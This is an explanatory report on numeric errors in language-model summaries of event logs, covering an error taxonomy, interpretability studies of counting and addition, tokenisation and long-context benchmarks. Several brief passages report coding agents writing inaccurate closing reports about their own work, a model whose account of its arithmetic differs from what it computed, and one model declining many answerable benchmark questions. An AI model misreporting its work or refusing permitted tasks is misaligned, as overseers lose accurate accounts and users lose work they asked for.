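# Factual errors in language-model summaries of numeric event logs

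## What an event log contains, and how a summary of it can be wrong

An event log is a table with one row per event. Each row gives at least a time, and usually also a duration, a value or a status. Web servers produce such tables, and so do fitness watches, bedside monitors and software agents whose actions go on record. Process mining, a field that reconstructs how an organisation works from its records, uses a stricter form of the same idea. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines an event as a tuple

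$$e = (c, a, t, d_1, \ldots, d_m)$$

in which *c* identifies the case (one customer order, say), *a* the activity, *t* the timestamp, and the *d* terms any further attributes. Duration has no place of its own here. It is one of the optional attributes, so a perfectly valid log can lack it. The field also has a standard file format for exchanging logs, the Extensible Event Stream, which *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) for Process Mining (Technical Report)* (2023) describes.

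Long logs are tedious to read, and several companies now offer tools that summarise them in prose. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, introduced a tool that summarises the results of server-log queries in *Amazon CloudWatch Logs Insights launches Query Results Summarization and OpenSearch PPL enhancements* (2025). Another AWS tool takes questions such as "What's the average request size by week?" and bases its summary on the first ten records of the result, according to AWS's *View AI Assistant generated query result summaries on the Discover page*. Google sells owners of fitness trackers a Health Coach, which sends a breakdown after a workout and a recap of the day in the evening. Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, describe the component that fetches, analyses and summarises the sleep and workout data, writing code when necessary.

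Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, summarise their own actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these agents' closing reports with their recorded actions across thousands of sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave out most rows, but the figures it includes can still be correct. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, holds that a log summary is useful only while it stays faithful to concrete evidence.

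Summarizing an event log is a form of what researchers call data-to-text generation, which means producing text from structured data. A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are roughly four characters long in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model's context is all the text it can read at once, counted in tokens. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory. In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and these steps also take up room in the context, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains.

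### An example log

The following log is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It records six runs of jobs on one server.

| Run | Start (UTC) | Duration (ms) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March 2026, 23:40 | 1,500,000 | ok |
| 2 | 3 March 2026, 00:00 | 600,000 | failed |
| 3 | 3 March 2026, 08:15 | 90,000 | failed |
| 4 | 3 March 2026, 08:20 | 2,700,000 | ok |
| 5 | 4 March 2026, 14:00 | 1,200,000 | ok |
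| 6 | 4 March 2026, 14:10 | 1,800,000 | failed |

The log has six rows, one for each run. Runs 1, 4 and 5 ended ok and runs 2, 3 and 6 failed, so there are three of each. Calculating one figure from many rows, such as a count, sum, average or maximum, is called aggregation.

A minute has 60,000 milliseconds, so the six durations come to 25, 10, 1.5, 45, 20 and 30 minutes. The longest run is run 4, at 45 minutes. Adding all six gives the summed duration:

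$$25 + 10 + 1.5 + 45 + 20 + 30 = 131.5 \text{ minutes}$$

This figure counts overlapping time more than once. Run 1 lasted until 00:05 on 3 March, five minutes after run 2 had begun, and run 5 lasted until 14:20 on 4 March, ten minutes into run 6. Subtracting both overlaps gives the busy time, the time during which at least one run was in progress:

$$131.5 - 5 - 10 = 116.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The four separate stretches of activity (30, 1.5, 45 and 40 minutes) also add up to 116.5 minutes. An engineer who wants to know how long the machine was occupied needs this total, while a provider that bills every run separately would charge for 131.5 minutes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) needed the engineer's kind of total to measure how long agents spent sorting out their own faulty reports, so their scripts merged overlapping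 intervals to count parallel work once.

The time span runs from the start of the first event to the end of the last. Here it is 39 hours, from 23:40 on 2 March to 14:40 on 4 March, when run 6 ended. Subtracting the first start from the last start gives 38.5 hours, because it leaves out the half hour that run 6 took. The server was busy for only about 5% of the time span, so a summary that confuses busy time with the time span can be wrong by a factor of about twenty.

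### A wrong summary of the log

Suppose a model reads this table and writes the following (also invented):

> Over the past week the server ran 8 jobs. Five succeeded and two failed. The longest took 45 seconds.

The wording is unremarkable, and every figure in it is wrong.

The log covers 39 of the 168 hours in a week, so a model given only the table had no grounds for writing "week". Perhaps someone pulled a full week of records and the server was idle on the other days, but the table does not include the dates of the query.

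The 8 looks invented, since the table has six rows and no selection from them makes eight. The sentence doesn't show whether the model miscounted or never counted. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case in which a coding agent created four to-do files beside six existing ones, then reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14 instead of 10. Adding the four new files twice would produce 14, though nothing in the case establishes that this happened.

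Five successes and two failures add up to seven, not the reported total of 8. A reader can catch this without seeing the log, but the mismatch does not show which figures are wrong. In another log, a cancelled job might account for the difference, but here every row is either ok or failed. The correct total is 6, with 3 successes and 3 failures. Changing the 8 to a 7 would make the summary consistent, but all three counts would still be wrong.

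The longest run took 2,700,000 milliseconds, which is 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. The summary gives 45 seconds, which is too small by a factor of 60 and shorter than the shortest run in the table, which took 90 seconds.

### Types of error

These faults, and a few that the invented summary happens to lack, fall under five names.

| Type | Definition | Example from the log above |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | A figure that stands in the log, but with a wrong value or attached to the wrong thing | "Run 5 took 45 minutes" (run 4 did) |
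| Computing error | A wrong figure that the writer had to work out from several rows or values | "The server ran 8 jobs" (it ran 6) |
| Unsupported figure | A figure that the log neither contains nor allows anyone to derive | "Processor load averaged 70%" (no load data) |
| Scale error | A figure that is wrong because of a mistaken unit or time scale | "The longest took 45 seconds" (45 minutes) |
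| Inconsistent total | A total that disagrees with the parts in the same summary | "8 jobs", with five successes and two failures |

The distinction between copying and computing errors comes from Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, who studied computer-written basketball reports. Their annotators also marked wrong names and words. One mistake can belong to two categories. The 8 is a computing error and also part of an inconsistent total. The term "unsupported figure" is more useful if reserved for questions that can't be answered from the log. The log shows how many jobs ran, so the 8 is better left out of that category, although it might fit the literal definition because nobody can derive an 8 from the table.

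A real summary can contain more than one type of error. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) reports a summary of a patient's blood pressure that understated the peak as 150 mmHg and placed the episode in the wrong half hour. A peak is the maximum of many readings, so the first mistake is a computing error. The second could be a copying error or another computing error, depending on whether the monitoring data listed the episode's start and end or the model had to find them.

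This report counts a wrong figure in a summary as an error even if nothing follows from it, because readers take figures from a summary for their own purposes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose failures in cloud systems, uses a more lenient rule. It has a category for arithmetic and aggregation mistakes, such as reporting a 20% rise in an error rate as 200%, but its annotators recalculate the figure and mark a mistake only if it materially affects the conclusion. That rule is reasonable for a diagnosis, whose purpose is to reach a conclusion, but too lenient for a summary. This report uses the same check and calls it recomputation, which means working out a stated figure again from the log with ordinary code and comparing the two.

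Some sentences do not fit the scheme neatly. "The server was busy for about two hours" is correct if a rounded figure counts as correct whenever the true value rounds to it, since the busy time is 1.94 hours. But the summed duration is 2.19 hours, which also rounds to two, so a model that used the summed duration by mistake would have written the same sentence. "Exactly 120 minutes" would be wrong for either quantity. "A few hours" is too vague to check by recomputation.

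A run with no recorded end is harder to summarize. If the duration of run 6 were blank because the process crashed or was still going, the count of six runs would still be correct, but the total duration would be unknown. The other five durations add up to 101.5 minutes, so "at least 101.5 minutes" would be correct. Giving the total as "101.5 minutes" would treat the blank as zero without any indication. A total of "131.5 minutes" would be unsupported even if run 6 did take half an hour, because nobody could work that out from the table. "The longest run took 45 minutes" would also need a qualifier, since run 6 might have taken longer.

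Then there is the true figure on the wrong quantity. "The server was busy for 131.5 minutes" uses a number that is correct for the summed duration. It is a computing error all the same, and a checker that only asks whether 131.5 is a correct total of *something* will miss it. With "Run 5 took 45 minutes" there is a further puzzle, because one could repair either the run number or the duration. Thomson and Reiter met this in a sentence that credited one player with another's points, rebounds and assists. Changing the name fixes the sentence in one step and changing the statistics takes three, so they told annotators to choose the repair with the fewest corrections. For run 5 both repairs take one step, and it is a single copying error either way. (Questions can be ambiguous as well: run 1 crosses midnight, so "how many runs were there on 3 March?" has more than one right answer.)

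### The word "hallucination"

Researchers often call these errors "hallucinations", though they dispute the word's meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In its data-to-text example, a table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. A sentence giving the record as 18-4 is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the table. A sentence adding that Houston has won two straight games is an extrinsic hallucination because it can't be confirmed or refuted from the table, though it may be true.

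Other researchers use the word for statements that are false about the world. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give an example that separates the two senses. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose keeping "factuality" for truth about the world and "hallucination" for conflict with the input or the training data. On their account, a model whose training data ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups both kinds of failure under one heading.

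The loosest usage of "hallucination" covers any mistake. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) comes close to this by formally defining a hallucination as any response outside the set of correct or appropriate ones. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield's complaint that this habit has made the term nearly worthless. Willison himself had applied the word in 2024 to a Google search summary about a film sequel that did not exist. Readers objected that the model had correctly summarised the search results, which included a fan-fiction page.

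Because of this disagreement, two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Usage does not seem to be settling. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 papers, with a survey of 171 practitioners, that found the definition drifting.

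Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that anyone using the word "hallucination" should first name the reference that decides what is true, the part of it that the model could see, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. For a summary of an event log, the log is the reference, and it overrides any other source. The model can usually see the whole log, but if a tool passes on only the first ten records, the summary can be faithful to those ten and wrong about the rest. Such a summary still counts as wrong here, because its reader takes it to describe the whole log.

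This report therefore uses "hallucination" in the first sense, unfaithful to the input, but mostly uses the narrower names in the table. If the server's clock ran an hour slow, a summary that repeats the recorded times contains no error in this sense, even though the times are wrong. Writing 131.5 minutes where the log leaves the duration blank is an error, even if the figure happens to be right. Liu and colleagues would not call the invented duration a hallucination, since they reserve the word for claims that are false according to the reference and label claims it does not settle as unknown. They also limit it to errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, as opposed to bad planning or a trained habit of sounding confident. Someone who has only the summary and the log cannot tell which of these caused an error, so the error types used here describe the figure and leave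 its cause open.

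## Theory and study of model internals: how a model counts and adds

A program counts the rows of a log by adding one to a stored whole number for each row, which gives an exact total for six rows or six million. A language model reading the same log instead turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal state, and updates that list through a fixed stack of layers. Components called attention heads let the state at one token take in information from earlier tokens. To write the total, the model has to compute it from these states in a single pass through the layers, unless it has first written out some working.

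An attention head computes a weighted average. Its output at position *t* is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_s v_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{a_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{a_r}}$$

where $v_s$ is the information at token *s* and $a_s$ is a score for how relevant that token is. The weights always add up to one, which is awkward for counting, because the average of identical things is the same however many there are. Take a simplified head that gives equal weight to *N* matching rows and one unrelated token. The rows together receive N/(N + 1) of the weight. Going from one row to two raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3, while going from eight rows to nine raises it from 8/9 to 9/10, a step fifteen times smaller. Real models have many heads and layers as well as information about position, so they can do better than this. But the count still reaches them as a quantity that shades from one value into the next.

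In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a sentence that repeats the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. They left all four words in the sentence but directly and gradually reduced their weights in the attention sum. Llama 3 8B's answer fell from 4 to 1, whereas a model that counted each word once would have kept answering 4.

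Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To break lines at a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that several heads jointly estimate this count. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one quantity from a model's internal state. Early in the model, the probes recovered the character count with a typical error of five, on lines of up to 150 characters, and the representation became less precise as the count rose. Such an estimate is good enough to wrap text most of the time, but it would be too imprecise for reporting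 the number of failed jobs.

### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task much closer to counting events in a log. They inserted between 1 and 20 one-sentence records at random places in essays by the investor Paul Graham. Each record gave a city's score in an invented audit, and the models had to state how many records the passage contained. Passages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The researchers tested twelve groups of open models with reasoning mode off and on (in two groups, the two modes were separate sister models). With 14 counts, eight lengths and 30 passages for each combination, this produced 80,640 answers.

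Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages (1,000 tokens, or a page or two) was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Length can hardly explain errors in passages this short. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group, but long passages remained harder. With five records, the small model Gemma-4-E4B counted correctly every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000.

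Accuracy did not always decline smoothly with length. Given 20 records and no reasoning, the larger Gemma-4-31B got none of 30 passages right at 5,000 tokens, 21 right at 8,000 and none at 15,000. Shan and colleagues could not identify the cause.

To find the source of the difference, they looked inside two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on passages of about 10,000 tokens. Without reasoning, the relevant heads spread their attention over nearly all the records at once when the answer is due, and the resulting states overlap. A classifier that used the state at a given record to predict how many records had come so far was right 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. At the answer itself, neighbouring counts around 9 were about eight times harder to tell apart than neighbouring counts around 2, mainly because their average states lay closer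 together, as in the simplified head above.

With reasoning on, the model writes the records down one by one, and attention heads focus on the next record. On a matched set of ten-record passages, the classifier's accuracy for Qwen rose from 46% to 98%. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning, because it includes only correct, neatly numbered lists, and the visible numbers may have helped the classifier. On an unfiltered set, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. Reasoning therefore makes the running count easier for the classifier to identify, but in ordinary use the classifier still often gets it wrong.

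A classifier may detect information that the model does not use, so Shan and colleagues disabled attention heads to see how the model's counts changed. With reasoning off, disabling 32 of Qwen's heads that attend broadly to the records changed the answer by 55% of the true count on average, compared with 4% for 32 random heads in the same layers. With reasoning on, they disabled the heads that locate the next record (128 of Qwen's 1,152, and six in Gemma), and every final count was wrong. However, this second test had only ten cases per model, and disabling random heads also raised the failure rate, by 37 and 57 points in the two models.

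In their most telling experiment, they copied the internal state from one item into the item before it while the model was listing records without numbering them. If that state holds the model's place in the list, the model should then skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When each item got its own state back as a control, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma skipped one twice. After skipping, Qwen continued from the new place with no further intervention in all 24 cases, and Gemma did in 20 of 21. Copying a state in the other direction usually made the models repeat a record. The copied states contain a record's content as well as its position, so the experiment does not isolate a pure counter, but it does show how one disturbed state can make a model leave out an event or count it twice.

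Shan and colleagues also tested the last step, from the list to the total. When they blanked out the original records inside the model after the list was complete, accuracy did not change (97% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma). When they blanked out the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. By this step the model takes its total from its own list, not the passage, so any log row missing from the list will also be missing from the total.

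Writing out a list seems to matter more than the reasoning mode itself. When Shan and colleagues turned reasoning off and asked for a plain bulleted list followed by a total, Qwen gave a complete list and the correct total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so for 229.

Theorists had reason to expect that writing out intermediate steps would help. Between 2023 and 2024 several groups published proofs, which Shan and colleagues cite, about what transformers (the architecture behind nearly all language models) gain from such steps. A fixed stack of layers allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, but each token the model writes allows another pass through the stack. The proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights and do not show how often a trained one miscounts.

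Training also affects how accurately a model counts. Shan and colleagues trained two tiny transformers from scratch on the same counting problems and gave only one of them examples with written lists. The one with lists reached 95% accuracy, while the other stalled at 21%.

### How small failures add up

A model that lists events one at a time can fail at any of them. Let γ be the probability of a failure at one step. The model then gets through that step with probability 1 − γ. If the failures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply. The chance of getting through all *N* steps is

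$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\gamma)^N \approx 1 - N\gamma \quad \text{when } N\gamma \ll 1$$

Under the approximation on the right, doubling the number of events doubles the error rate as long as errors are rare. Longer logs require the full formula.

| Failure rate per step (γ) | 20 events | 100 events | 300 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

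A model that handles 99 out of 100 events correctly is more likely than not to miscount a log of 69 or more events. To have a 95% chance of counting 300 events correctly, it could fail on only about one event in 5,800.

Shan and colleagues propose this formula as a rough explanation. To test it, they added a term for failures unrelated to the number of records and fitted γ separately for each passage length. Then they left out one count at a time and predicted its result from the others. Their predictions for the median across model groups were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The fit is good, but the researchers inferred γ from the final answers and never observed individual failures. As they point out, the fit does not establish that the steps fail independently.

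Their own results give several reasons to doubt it. In the swap experiment, a disturbed place in the list carried over into the items that followed. A total can also be correct despite two errors, if the model skips one record and repeats another. Some failures have little to do with the number of steps. On passages of 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3-32B was right in 14 of 30 cases with reasoning and 22 of 30 without. Twelve of the reasoning runs used up their token limit, nine of them while repeating phrases.

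Dependence of this sort can make the formula overestimate the chance of at least one failure. Suppose one step in 100 fails on average, but failures come in runs of ten. A model would then get through a log of 100 events without a failure about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if failures were independent.

The formula can also overestimate accuracy, because γ is not constant. It rises with text length, and a log with more rows is normally a longer text, so the number of steps and the risk at each step grow together. When Shan and colleagues fitted a version with a length term to passages of up to 20,000 tokens and applied it to passages of 25,000 to 100,000, the typical error was 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. The formula is useful for seeing how quickly a small failure rate becomes a large one, but not for calculating a model's accuracy on a long log from its accuracy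 on a short one.

### How timestamps and numbers become tokens

Some of the problems start before the model's first layer, in the tokeniser, a separate program that cuts the text into tokens. It generally splits text according to which strings of characters are common, regardless of their meaning. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compares how different tokenisers split 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 written month first.

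| Tokeniser | Pieces |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10 / 27 / 16 / 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027 / 16 / 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102 / 716 / 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 1 / 0 / 2 / 7 / 1 / 6 / 0 / 6 |

OLMo's tokenizer happens to split the date between month, day and year. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the day, 27, grouping the 2 with the month and the 7 with the first two digits of the year.

Durations have the same problem. Llama's tokeniser keeps most two- and three-digit numbers whole and Qwen2.5's does not, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). In the example log, the longest run took 2,700,000 milliseconds and a shorter one took 600,000. If a tokeniser splits these numbers, written without commas, into groups of three digits from the left, they become 270 / 000 / 0 and 600 / 000. The longer run then begins with the smaller number, and the model has to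 work out the place value of that first group from the remaining ones.

It is harder to establish whether such cuts cause errors. Bhatia and colleagues devised a score for how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date and compared it with accuracy on questions involving dates. Across six models and four historical periods, more breakage went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.61). However, dates in the distant past or the future are presumably also rarer in the training text, which alone could lower accuracy. The comparison between date formats is more informative. Slashes and hyphens produce more pieces, yet models did better with them. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 71% on dates like 14/03/2025 and 61% on the same dates without the slashes. The position of the cuts seems to matter more than their number, so a log that keeps its separators is probably the safer input.

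Models can partly repair the damage. Bhatia and colleagues used probes to find the layer at which a model recognizes that two differently written dates are the same. For dates before 2010, this layer was a seventh of the way through Qwen2.5-7B and halfway through the 0.5-billion-parameter version. They conclude that larger models repair dates in earlier layers. This did not hold for dates between 2010 and 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter model needed 61% of its layers, slightly more than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

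*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to other languages. It reports that tokenisers break up dates especially heavily in Hausa, where they split the name of the month as well as the year.

### How a model adds

Schoolbook addition starts from the right and carries. A language model normally writes its answer from the left, so it has to account for carries from columns it has not yet reached. For example, 147 + 252 = 399 but 147 + 253 = 400, so a change in the last column can change the first digit of the sum. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models represent the digits of a sum fairly well when looking one column ahead is enough to settle the carry, and struggle when it is not. Adding more numbers makes this worse because the carry can take more values. With two numbers it is 0 or 1, but with the six durations in the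 example log it could be anything from 0 to 5.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the small model Qwen3-4B handles the carry when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a quantity called the carry potential, which is the amount flowing into a column from everything to its right:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal states follow Φ as a continuous quantity, with some noise. When Φ is close to a whole number, the noise can move the model's value to the other side of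 that number, which makes the digit wrong by one.

The example log has such a case. For the leading digit of the summed duration in milliseconds, the potential is 2.8 + 0.09 = 2.89. The carry should be 2, giving 7,890,000 ms, or 131.5 minutes. If the model carried 3 instead, the total would be 8,890,000 ms, or about 148 minutes. That would be a computing error, and a reader would see nothing odd in the figure.

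A model that writes a wrong digit often still holds the correct one internally. Probes could read it from Qwen3-4B's states, and Wen and colleagues recovered many correct answers by comparing two of these internal signals. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise traces failures on a simple counting task to how information is routed to the output. Shan and colleagues instead found that the states themselves were blurred, but the two studies used different tasks.

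A probe can find a carry in a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use it to add. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read carries from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, then tried to change them by inserting states from a matched problem with the opposite carry. If those states controlled the sum, one digit should have changed and the rest should have stayed the same. The better of two insertion methods produced this result in at most 12.5% of 64 cases, and the other never did. Either the carry is spread over the model in a way these methods miss, or the model does not calculate with anything that corresponds neatly to a carry.

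Other evidence also suggests that models do not follow the schoolbook method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reviews findings that models represent a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and that they solve sums with a collection of rules of thumb. It also reports that a small model trained specifically on arithmetic became much less accurate on numbers with more digits than it had practised on. Some of the mechanisms are quite general, though. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and times on the 24-hour clock. A fault in that mechanism could therefore affect an end time as well as a total.

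A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can differ from the computation it performed. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain such sums in its training text.

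Working that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, unlike an explanation it writes afterwards. Dalton measured how much Olmo's later predictions changed when it could no longer attend to particular statements in its working. In the fully trained version, statements about carries had more effect than randomly chosen ones. Writing out the working also raised that version's accuracy by 6 percentage points. So a list of durations above a total may well have contributed to the total. If a reader later asks where 131.5 minutes came from, the model's explanation is not evidence that the figure is right.

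### From small models to the largest

Almost all of these experiments used open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, whose internals researchers could examine. The exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose maker has access to its internals, and GPT-4o-mini, which Bhatia and colleagues could judge only by its answers. The largest current models are closed to outsiders, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to them.

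Large models probably have the same kind of difficulty, because they also read tokens, produce their answers a piece at a time and, as far as anyone outside can tell, rely on attention. Shan and colleagues found the same contrast between broad and one-by-one attention in Qwen and Gemma, two model families from different companies. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features in open models similar to the character-counting structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

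The error rates of smaller models do not carry over to larger ones. With reasoning on, the average accuracy of the four Gemma-4 models in the counting test rose with size, from 79% for the smallest to 92%, 93% and 99%. Under the step-failure formula, a miscount becomes more likely than not at about 0.69/γ events, so reducing γ from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise that threshold from 69 events to nearly 700. Only direct tests can show how much the largest models have improved. Outsiders can run such tests without seeing internal states. Shan and colleagues suggest asking a closed model to list the items before it gives the total, so that anyone can compare the list with the source.

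## Controlled tests of counts and totals

Most benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers) for long inputs ask for one or two facts hidden in irrelevant text. A total is harder because it depends on nearly every row, so a model that overlooks one of them gets it wrong. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the *OOLONG* benchmark to test this case and have since added results for newer models.

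### The design of Oolong

Oolong's synthetic part starts from ten existing collections of labelled short texts, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam. Bertsch and colleagues removed the few items that GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick both mislabelled, so each remaining item should be easy to classify on its own. For each input, they picked a mix of labels, drew enough items to fill 95% of the intended length, and gave every item a date and a user ID. The model sees the texts, dates and IDs but not the labels. Inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, an input contains roughly 300 to 3,000 items, depending on text length.

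Such an input looks like an event log with the status column missing, and the questions have obvious equivalents for a log. Counting questions are about which label is most common or how many items have a given label (in a log, how many runs failed). User questions are about, for example, which user has the most items with a given label (in a log, which machine failed most often). Timeline questions compare periods, for instance to find the month when one label first outnumbered another. The prompt states the number of items, so a model never has to count the rows, although the row count is often the first figure in a summary of a log.

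Answers that are labels, dates or user IDs have to match exactly. A numerical answer $\hat{y}$ earns partial credit according to its distance from the true value $y$:

$$\text{score} = 0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|}$$

If the true count is 37 and the model answers 40, it scores 0.75³, or 0.42. A miss of ten scores 0.06. A summary that reports 40 failed runs instead of 37 is wrong, so an average score of 50% on numerical questions overstates the share of correct answers. The score also depends only on the absolute error, so an answer that is 1% too high loses a quarter of the credit when the true count is 100 and nearly all of it when the true count is 1,000. Longer inputs have larger counts, so some of the decline with length may come from the scoring.

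### Scores by length

Each length has 400 questions. In the main runs, the models received the whole input at once and had no code to count for them.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71 | 48 | 39 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 among the 15 models that Bertsch and colleagues tested at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 scored 23, half the score of the older GPT-5, largely because it declined to answer many of the questions. Timeline questions, which require the model to sort items by date before counting them, were consistently the hardest. They also separated strong models from weak ones. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large when the answer was a date as when it was a label.

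A model could fail these questions because it misclassifies items or because it fails to find and add them up correctly. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues retested four models with the correct label printed beside every item. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs, although it should have been if many small labelling mistakes were accumulating, and GPT-5-nano gained no more than GPT-5. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the relevant items and adding them up.

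Of Oolong's results, this one matters most for event logs, because a log with a status column is already labelled. The result depends on the items being easy to classify. In a log of free-text error messages, deciding which messages refer to the same fault might cause many more mistakes.

### Reasoning that uses up the token limit

Part of the decline with length comes from unanswered questions. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning on 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. Google's interface returns nothing in that case, which scores zero. The inputs filled only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context, so its output limit mattered more than its input limit. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's share of missing answers fell to 11.8% and its score rose slightly, for reasons that Bertsch and colleagues could not identify.

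The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than random guessing. Of 2,400 of its reasoning texts, 56.3% never reached an answer, and about a quarter contained back-and-forth about whether the task was feasible. The model apparently tried to label every item before identifying the ones relevant to the question. A similar listing strategy helped the small models in Shan and colleagues' study, but the list becomes too long when the input has thousands of items. Similarly, a higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5-nano's scores on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

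These failures are fairly harmless to someone reading a summary, since a missing answer is easy to notice. Because of them, though, a low score at 256,000 tokens does not show how often a model states a wrong total.

DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Oolong's other part, where the inputs are transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Questions include how many times the players rolled dice in an episode, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. Most lines are irrelevant to a given question. On single episodes of about 55,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 scored 48 and GPT-5 scored 59. GPT-5 scored 37 on inputs of 175,000 tokens. The transcripts are less like a log than the synthetic inputs are, because the model first has to determine what counts as an event, which is already settled in a log's rows. For example, when a player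 takes back a roll and repeats it, the two count as one.

### Newer models on the same questions

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, October 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on newly generated questions of the synthetic kind. The model's score fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 60 at 40,000 and 48 at 320,000. With only 30 questions per length, the individual steps mean little, but the overall decline resembles the earlier one. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the mix of questions differs.) The same model scored about 95 at nearly every length on RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests finding planted facts. A model can evidently find single items in a very long text and still fail to total them.

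A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which of these abilities it tests. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) includes Counting-Stars among its tests. This benchmark scatters 32 marked numbers through a long text, and the model has to recover them all. It tests copying, because the model doesn't have to work out a total.

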